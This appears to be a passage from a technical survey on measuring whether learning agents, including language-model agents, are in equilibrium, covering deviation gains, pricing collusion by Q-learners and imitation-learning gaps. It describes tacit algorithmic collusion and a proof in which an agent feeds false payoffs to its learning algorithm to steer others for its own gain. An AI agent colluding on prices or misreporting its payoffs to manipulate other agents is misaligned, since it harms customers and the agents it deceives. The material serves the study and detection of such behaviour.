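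When several deviations are profitable, the tester can detect them sooner by limiting the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the probability of any false alarm. In one experiment, a game with four stakes had two weak deviations, each gaining about 0.033. The threshold was 20 for a single stake but 10 if two stakes reached it together. In all 300 runs, the tester raised the alarm at least as early with this rule as with the stricter one.

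The test assumes that agents draw their moves from the same probabilities in every round, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn or react to earlier rounds. It also requires data on what every alternative move would have earned. Because it holds the others' moves fixed, it measures only a stage-game gain.

Gauthier and colleagues consider it intractable to test directly for equilibrium in games where actions change the future situation. They instead test whether an agent still follows a given policy, by comparing how probable its actions are under that policy and under an alternative. An agent can pass this test even if its policy leaves a large deviation gain, but the test could still be useful for confirming that a supposedly frozen agent hasn't changed.

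### Freezing a language-model agent

A language model is a frozen policy only if the tester fixes everything that affects its moves. Its weights don't normally change during a game, but a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, so the tester has to fix the exact version. The prompt also has to stay the same because it states the agent's goal and often suggests how to reach it.

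A language-model agent usually receives a record of earlier rounds, and it can change its behaviour as this record grows. The tester should fix the rule for what enters the record and start every test with the same contents, but let the record grow during play. If the record stayed fixed, the agent could not react to a deviation, and the test would measure only the stage-game gain.

Language models also usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same agent can make different moves in the same situation. The tester has to fix the settings that control this randomness and average over many games. The results will still be noisy, so the tester needs fresh evaluation runs, as in any other search.

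Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, show that the prompt can strongly affect how agents play. They had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two games against each other. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves.

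A more detailed prompt led pairs of agents close to the highest joint payoff. The example prompt in the paper explains that all agents earn more if they all lower their bids, recommends bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, and advises punishing an opponent who takes advantage. Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. Their results show that the model can carry out the plan in the prompt, but they are weak evidence that it would cooperate without such a plan. A deviation gain measured here depends on both the model and the prompt. The paper doesn't give the sampling settings, so another tester couldn't recreate exactly the same agents.

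### The profit forgone by matching a rival

In the bidding game, two agents compete for shares of a resource worth 2 in total to each of them. An agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of the bids, and it pays what it bids. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. In one round, an agent bid 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2, and it earned 0.567. It decided to stay at 0.1 to encourage its rival to lower its bid too. Its best response to a bid of 0.2 would have been about 0.43, which earns 0.935. If the agent expected its rival to bid 0.2 again, it gave up a stage-game gain of 0.37, or 65 per cent of its payoff, by staying at 0.1.

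In the other game, two firms each choose how much to produce, and each earns 15 minus the total quantity on every unit it produces. In equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75 and earns 28.125. In the run the paper describes, both agents started at 5. One lowered its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

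Yao and colleagues define the "Cost of Parity" as the profit an agent forgoes by matching its rival's quantity instead of playing its best response. This is the stage-game gain of an agent that matches. They don't report measured values, but the payoff formula supplies them. If the rival produces x, the best response is (15 − x)/2, which earns (15 − x)²/4. Matching earns x(15 − 2x). The difference is

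cost of parity = (15 − 3x)²/4.

An agent that matches its rival forgoes no profit at the equilibrium quantity of 5. If the rival produces 3.75, the best response is 5.625, which earns 31.64. An agent that produces 3.75 instead forgoes 3.52, or 12.5 per cent of its profit.

The researchers also varied each agent's value, the amount it earned per unit. An agent that matches a rival at 3.75 gives up 3.52 if its value is 15 and 19.1 if its value is 20. Agents kept matching when their values were similar but switched abruptly to best responses when the values were far apart. This suggests that the agents tolerate a limited loss for the sake of equality, although the paper gives no estimate of the limit.

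As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, later punishment can outweigh the stage-game gain. The researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the best response to 3.75, and the other raised its own quantity to 5. Suppose this reaction comes one round later and lasts for one round. The deviating agent first gains 3.52. If it then returns to 3.75, it earns 23.44 in the next round, 4.69 less than before, so its total gain from deviating for one round is −1.17. In the experiment, the researchers made the deviating agent cut its quantity to 2.5 before the other returned to 3.75. It is unknown whether the other agent would have resumed cooperation without this cut.

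The agents also knew when the game would end. Near the end, one raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5. With a known final round, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both to produce 5 throughout, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. So the agents' cooperation was not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but this does not show how much an opponent could have gained against them on the path of play.

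Yao and colleagues summarise each agent's behaviour with two weights, one on the other agent's profit and one on keeping quantities equal. They fit these weights to individual moves, but each move gives only one equation for two unknowns, so in several cases they assume that one weight is zero. The fitted weights can describe the moves but don't measure what the agent could have earned with a different plan.

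A tester could search for a profitable deviation by playing against a frozen agent. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts on small language models were a simple test of this kind, limited to particular deviations. In a ten-round quantity game, a tester could start with ten plans. Each plan would match the frozen agent until a chosen round, then play a best response to the agent's last quantity. Fifty games per plan would require 5,000 decisions from the frozen agent. The tester would then rerun the most profitable plan in new games to get a lower bound on the full-policy gain for that model version, prompt, memory rule and sampling setting.

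## Why agents leave gains untaken, and which instabilities the test misses

An agent may keep its strategy when learning resumes, even if a tester has found a profitable deviation. It changes its strategy only if it estimates that another strategy would earn more, and it can keep underestimating one that it doesn't try. Even a gain of zero rules out only profitable changes by one agent while the others' strategies stay fixed.

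### Beliefs that experience never corrects

In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs must be right about what happens when everyone follows their strategies, but they can be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because observations don't contradict correct beliefs about the others' strategies, but not every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

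The two unconditional cooperators from the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.6 may each believe that the other plays grim trigger. Each then expects at most 6.5 from defecting now and 7.5 from cooperating, so both cooperate. A grim-trigger player would also cooperate in every round, so neither agent sees evidence against its belief. The true full-policy gain is 5, but neither agent has a reason to look for it. A single accidental defection would expose the mistake, because the other agent would keep cooperating.

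Q-learning agents estimate payoffs instead of forming beliefs about strategies, but the same thing can happen to them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggested that this is why their pricing agents left an average gain of 17.5 per cent untaken. The exploration schedule in the original pricing study makes the explanation plausible. An algorithm revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price, so it needs random prices to learn about those it doesn't prefer. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price after t periods was e^(−0.000004t). After the first million periods, an algorithm would therefore charge only about 4,600 more random prices on average, however long it trained.

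If the pair has already settled on constant prices, each of the 15 prices gets about 305 of these trials, which is plenty to learn what a one-period price cut earns. But a particular sequence of two random prices occurs only about once in five sessions, and a sequence of three about once in 6,600. The algorithms tried far more sequences early in training, but the rival was also choosing many prices at random then, so what they learned may not apply to its final policy. This could explain why the gains in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit came mostly from longer deviations.

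### Calculating the profit from untried prices

An agent can avoid this problem if it can work out what an untried action would have earned. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared pricing algorithms with and without this ability. In its simplest market, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 to produce. Customers buy one unit in total, from the cheaper firm, if its price is at most 10. The firms choose from 100 prices between 0.1 and 10, and their algorithms maximise only current profit. The Nash equilibrium price is just above 2, and the monopoly price is 10.

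Suppose one firm charges 7 and its rival charges 8. With asynchronous updating, the first firm's algorithm revises only its estimate for a price of 7. With synchronous updating, it also uses the rival's price to calculate what it would have earned at every other price, and revises all its estimates. A synchronous algorithm therefore has the information to calculate its stage-game gain in every period.

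Asker and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each type. The median price quickly fell to the Nash level with synchronous updating, but stayed far above cost with asynchronous updating. At such prices, a firm could gain a great deal by undercutting its rival. If both firms charge 8 and share the customers equally, each earns 3, but a firm that cut its price to 7.90 would earn 5.90. The asynchronous algorithms can miss this gain because they stop changing their prices once each rates its current price highest and further experience neither lowers that rating nor raises another. Asker and colleagues also prove that, for algorithms that maximise current profit, synchronous updating leads to Nash prices under mild conditions, including with other demand formulas.

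Random exploration was a poor substitute. The researchers let asynchronous algorithms explore for twice as long as the algorithms had previously needed to settle, but this had only limited success in lowering prices. Calvano and colleagues found instead that algorithms without memory almost always settled on prices near cost if they explored at random. The results may differ because the studies used different amounts of exploration.

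Using the fact that customers buy at least as much at a lower price worked much better than exploration. A firm that sells half a unit at 8 would have sold at least half a unit at 7.90 and earned at least 2.95. If the algorithm's estimate for 7.90 is lower, the algorithm can correct it without trying that price or knowing what the rival charged.

When the algorithms valued future profit and could react to past prices, synchronous updating led to prices well below those with asynchronous updating but still above the competitive level. An algorithm can calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but the effect on later profits depends on how the rival reacts. Asker and colleagues attribute part of the remaining overpricing to the threat that a rival will punish a price cut. They also compared these algorithms with ones that could not react to past prices, and found that a significant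 part of the overpricing had nothing to do with punishment.

### Retraining one agent against a fixed rival

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) uses untaken gains to test for collusion. Courthoud trained Q-learning agents in the market from the original pricing study, then kept one agent's strategy fixed and retrained the other against it. When the pair had been colluding, the retrained agent learned to exploit its rival with strategies more complex than a single price cut, but when they had been pricing competitively, retraining found no better strategy.

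This is good evidence that the agents missed the gain because of how they learned, since the same kind of algorithm could find it once the rival's policy stopped changing. It is weaker evidence that retraining detects collusion in general. Some punishment schemes leave nothing to exploit, although Courthoud argues that an algorithm able to learn a punishment scheme should also be able to learn to exploit one. Two patient grim-trigger players, for example, are already playing best responses, so the test would classify the most stable kind of collusion as competitive. It would also flag Asker and colleagues' asynchronous algorithms as collusive, although they overprice without any ability to punish. The test detects high prices that are not in equilibrium, which Q-learning agents usually produce.

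Courthoud also trained agents that could see only their own past prices. They still learned to keep prices high, because an agent that cut its price then reacted to its own cut in a way that lowered its profit. He calls this self-punishment. Testing a one-period price cut would show a loss, because the agent then returns to its learned policy and punishes itself. But the rival can't see the cut, so a lasting cut would be profitable, as it would against Eschenbaum and colleagues' algorithms that saw only their own prices.

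Retraining in a real market would be expensive, and the tester would have to control every firm's algorithm to keep the rivals fixed. Courthoud therefore proposes retraining an algorithm on its own recent data, and reports that this also reveals exploitable collusion in his simulations. The data only cover rivals' reactions to prices the firm charged, so the method will probably work badly if prices had stopped varying before the records began.

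### Copying equilibrium players exactly

In the pricing studies, it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from mistakes on path rather than off path. Research on imitation learning, in which programs copy recorded behaviour, can separate the two. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, construct a game in which a copy matches two equilibrium players perfectly in every situation they visit, yet leaves a gain almost as large as the highest payoff in the game.

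The game lasts H periods, and both agents always receive the same reward. Each can choose action 1, 2 or 3. If both start with action 1, they follow a path with no reward. If agent 1 starts with action 2 instead, they reach a fork. If agent 1 then chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1, they enter a path that gives a reward of 1 in each of the remaining H − 2 periods. If agent 2 chooses action 3 at the fork, agent 1 can't reach that path.

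| Situation | Original players | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fork, never reached in normal play | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1's full-policy gain | 0 | H − 2 |

Agent 1 can choose action 2 against the copy at the start and again at the fork, which raises its payoff from 0 to 98 if H is 100. More recordings would not help, because the original players never visit the fork. The deviation requires both changes, so a tester who forced only the first and then returned agent 1 to its copied policy would miss it.

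*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) extends the example to games without a final period, where the gain grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). As printed, this version also pays 1 at the fork, which would give the original players a profitable deviation too. The earlier paper's payoffs avoid this problem and give a gain of 0.95²/0.05, or about 18, when δ = 0.95.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that an exact copy has no deviation gain if the original players are in Nash equilibrium and visit every situation with positive probability. The copy must match both their actions and how often each situation occurs. In one example, a copy visits three situations as often as the original players but chooses different actions. It earns −1 per period while the original players earn 2/3, and one agent could recover the whole difference by changing its action.

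Real copies are never exact, so Tang and colleagues derive a limit on how much larger the copy's deviation gain can be than the original players'. Apart from a constant factor, the limit for ordinary imitation is

εuH/β.

Here ε is the average copying error, u is an upper bound on how much a single wrong action can change the long-run payoff, and β is the smallest share of time that the original players spend in any situation. With ε = 0.001, u = 1, H = 100 and β = 0.01, the expression equals 10. If the rarest situation occurs once in 10,000 periods, it equals 1,000, far more than any agent could gain in a game of that length. At the fork β is zero, so the expression gives no limit.

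Tang and colleagues propose two methods that remove β from the formula, which reduces the expression to 0.1 in both cases. The first gives extra weight to copying errors in situations that a deviating agent would reach, but it still requires the original players to visit every situation occasionally. The second asks the original players what they would do in situations that the recordings don't cover.

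Bergerault and colleagues also bound the gain without full coverage if each original player's strategy is a best response to anything the others might do. For n agents, the gain is then at most 2nε/(1 − δ)². With two agents and δ = 0.95, this bound is 1.6 when ε is 0.001, but it reaches 40, the largest gain possible, when ε is 0.025. The condition excludes agreements that depend on punishment, because an agent that cooperates only to avoid punishment would do better to defect against an opponent that never punishes.

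### Learners that circle an equilibrium

Learning agents may not stay at an equilibrium even if every agent's gain there is zero. In rock-paper-scissors, both gains are zero when each player chooses every action one third of the time. Suppose two players start close to these probabilities and, at each step, both add to each action's probability 0.1 times its expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. If one player chooses rock slightly too often, the other shifts towards paper, the first then shifts towards scissors, and so on. The sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and one third grows by 3 per cent at each step, so their distance from equilibrium doubles about every 47 steps until one of the probabilities reaches zero.

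The measured gain can depend on what the tester freezes. Suppose both players start with rock and always switch to the action that beats the opponent's last one, so both cycle through rock, paper and scissors together. If the tester freezes their latest actions, each player could gain 1 by switching, and NashConv is 2. If the tester freezes their average behaviour over a full cycle, every action has a probability of one third and NashConv is 0. The second result correctly shows that the average strategy is safe to use, but it does not mean the players have stopped changing.

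### Agents that deviate together

A profile can have zero gain for every agent and still be unstable if several agents can change their strategies together. In the imitation example, neither of the original players can gain alone, but both would earn H − 2 if agent 1 chose action 2 at the start and at the fork and agent 2 chose action 1 at the fork. In the pricing market, firms that both charge the competitive price have no individual reason to change it, but each would earn 51 per cent more if both moved to the monopoly price, as they could under a cartel agreement.

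*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) measures the average gain per member when a group deviates. It uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0.

| Arrangement | Largest gain from deviating alone | Average gain from deviating together | Total payoff |
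|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A coin toss decides who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

No arrangement in this game removes both kinds of gain, so Liu and colleagues look for the one that minimizes the largest gain available to any group or single agent, which here is the coin toss. An agent assigned to cooperate could earn 0.2 more by defecting, but it has that role only half the time, so its expected gain is 0.1. If both agents instead agreed to cooperate, their total payoff would rise from 1.0 to 1.2, a gain of 0.1 each.

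If no agent may gain more than ε by deviating alone, the highest total payoff the agents can reach in this game is 0.4 when ε is 0 and 1.0 when ε is 0.1. Raising the total to 1.2 requires an ε of 0.4, so most of the benefit comes from tolerating a small gain. A designer who trains agents only to minimise their deviation gains would choose mutual defection and give up this benefit. However, the coin toss requires a shared signal, and agents that know about the remaining gain may try to take it.

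Checking every group of agents quickly becomes impractical, because twenty agents can form more than a million groups and each group may have many joint deviations. Liu and colleagues prove that finding the arrangement with the smallest gains is hard in general, and their algorithm is fast only when each agent's payoff depends on few others. For large populations, a tester will usually have to choose which groups to check, such as agents that have the same owner or can communicate with each other.

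### Switching to another learning algorithm

Den Boer and colleagues found that a firm could earn more by replacing its Q-learning algorithm while its rival kept using one. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, prove a general result of this kind for "completely uncoupled" algorithms, which use only an agent's own past actions and payoffs. If such an algorithm always leads the agents to the highest total payoff, then in at least one game some agent can earn more by switching to another algorithm.

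In the proof, the deviating agent keeps the original algorithm but feeds it false payoffs. The other agents' algorithms can't detect this, so the group maximises a total that includes the false payoffs. Shah and Marden show this in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent earns 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 0.8 and the other agent earns 0. The deviating agent replaces its payoff of 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.02. Mutual cooperation then appears to produce a total of 0.52, while defecting against a cooperator appears to produce 0.9, so the group settles on the deviating agent defecting while the other cooperates. This gives the deviating agent 0.8 instead of 0.5.

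An ordinary test would also have detected a problem here, because an agent can gain 0.3 by defecting against a cooperator. But the same method works in games where the ordinary test finds no profitable deviation. Suppose two agents must choose between A and B, and both earn 0 if they choose differently.

| Outcome | Payoffs of agents 1 and 2 | True total | Total with agent 2's false payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
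| Both choose A | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Both choose B | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

If both agents run the original algorithm with their true payoffs, they settle on A. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only its own action. But if agent 2 runs the algorithm with payoffs of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of its true payoffs of 0.5 and 0.7, they settle on B and agent 2 earns 0.7 instead of 0.5. A tester who froze the final actions would find no gain, because this deviation works only while the other agent is still learning.

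A faulty agent can disrupt the group without trying to gain anything. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, if one agent always cooperates, the other agent's algorithm learns to defect. Their total payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.8, even though the faulty agent cooperates, as it would in the best outcome. Shah and Marden suggest that agents may need to communicate or coordinate to withstand such failures.

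### When an untaken gain may be harmless

It can be reasonable for an agent to leave a gain untaken if finding it would cost more than it is worth. Suppose an agent gives up c in each of n periods while it experiments, and then earns an extra g in every later period. The search pays only if

g × δⁿ > c × (1 − δⁿ).

If the search takes 100 periods and δ is 0.95, g must be at least 168 times c for the search to be worthwhile. If δ is 0.999, g only has to exceed about a tenth of c. An impatient agent could therefore be right to ignore even a large gain if the cost of search counts as part of its payoff. This supports treating an ε-Nash equilibrium as stable if ε is small compared with the cost of finding a better strategy.

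But search can be much easier for someone else. A competitor with a copy of a frozen policy can look for weaknesses in a simulator without losing any profit. Once someone finds a weakness, others can exploit it too, as one human player did with the attack on KataGo. And a deviation that gains an agent too little to be worth pursuing can still greatly affect others, as in the earlier game with options A and B.
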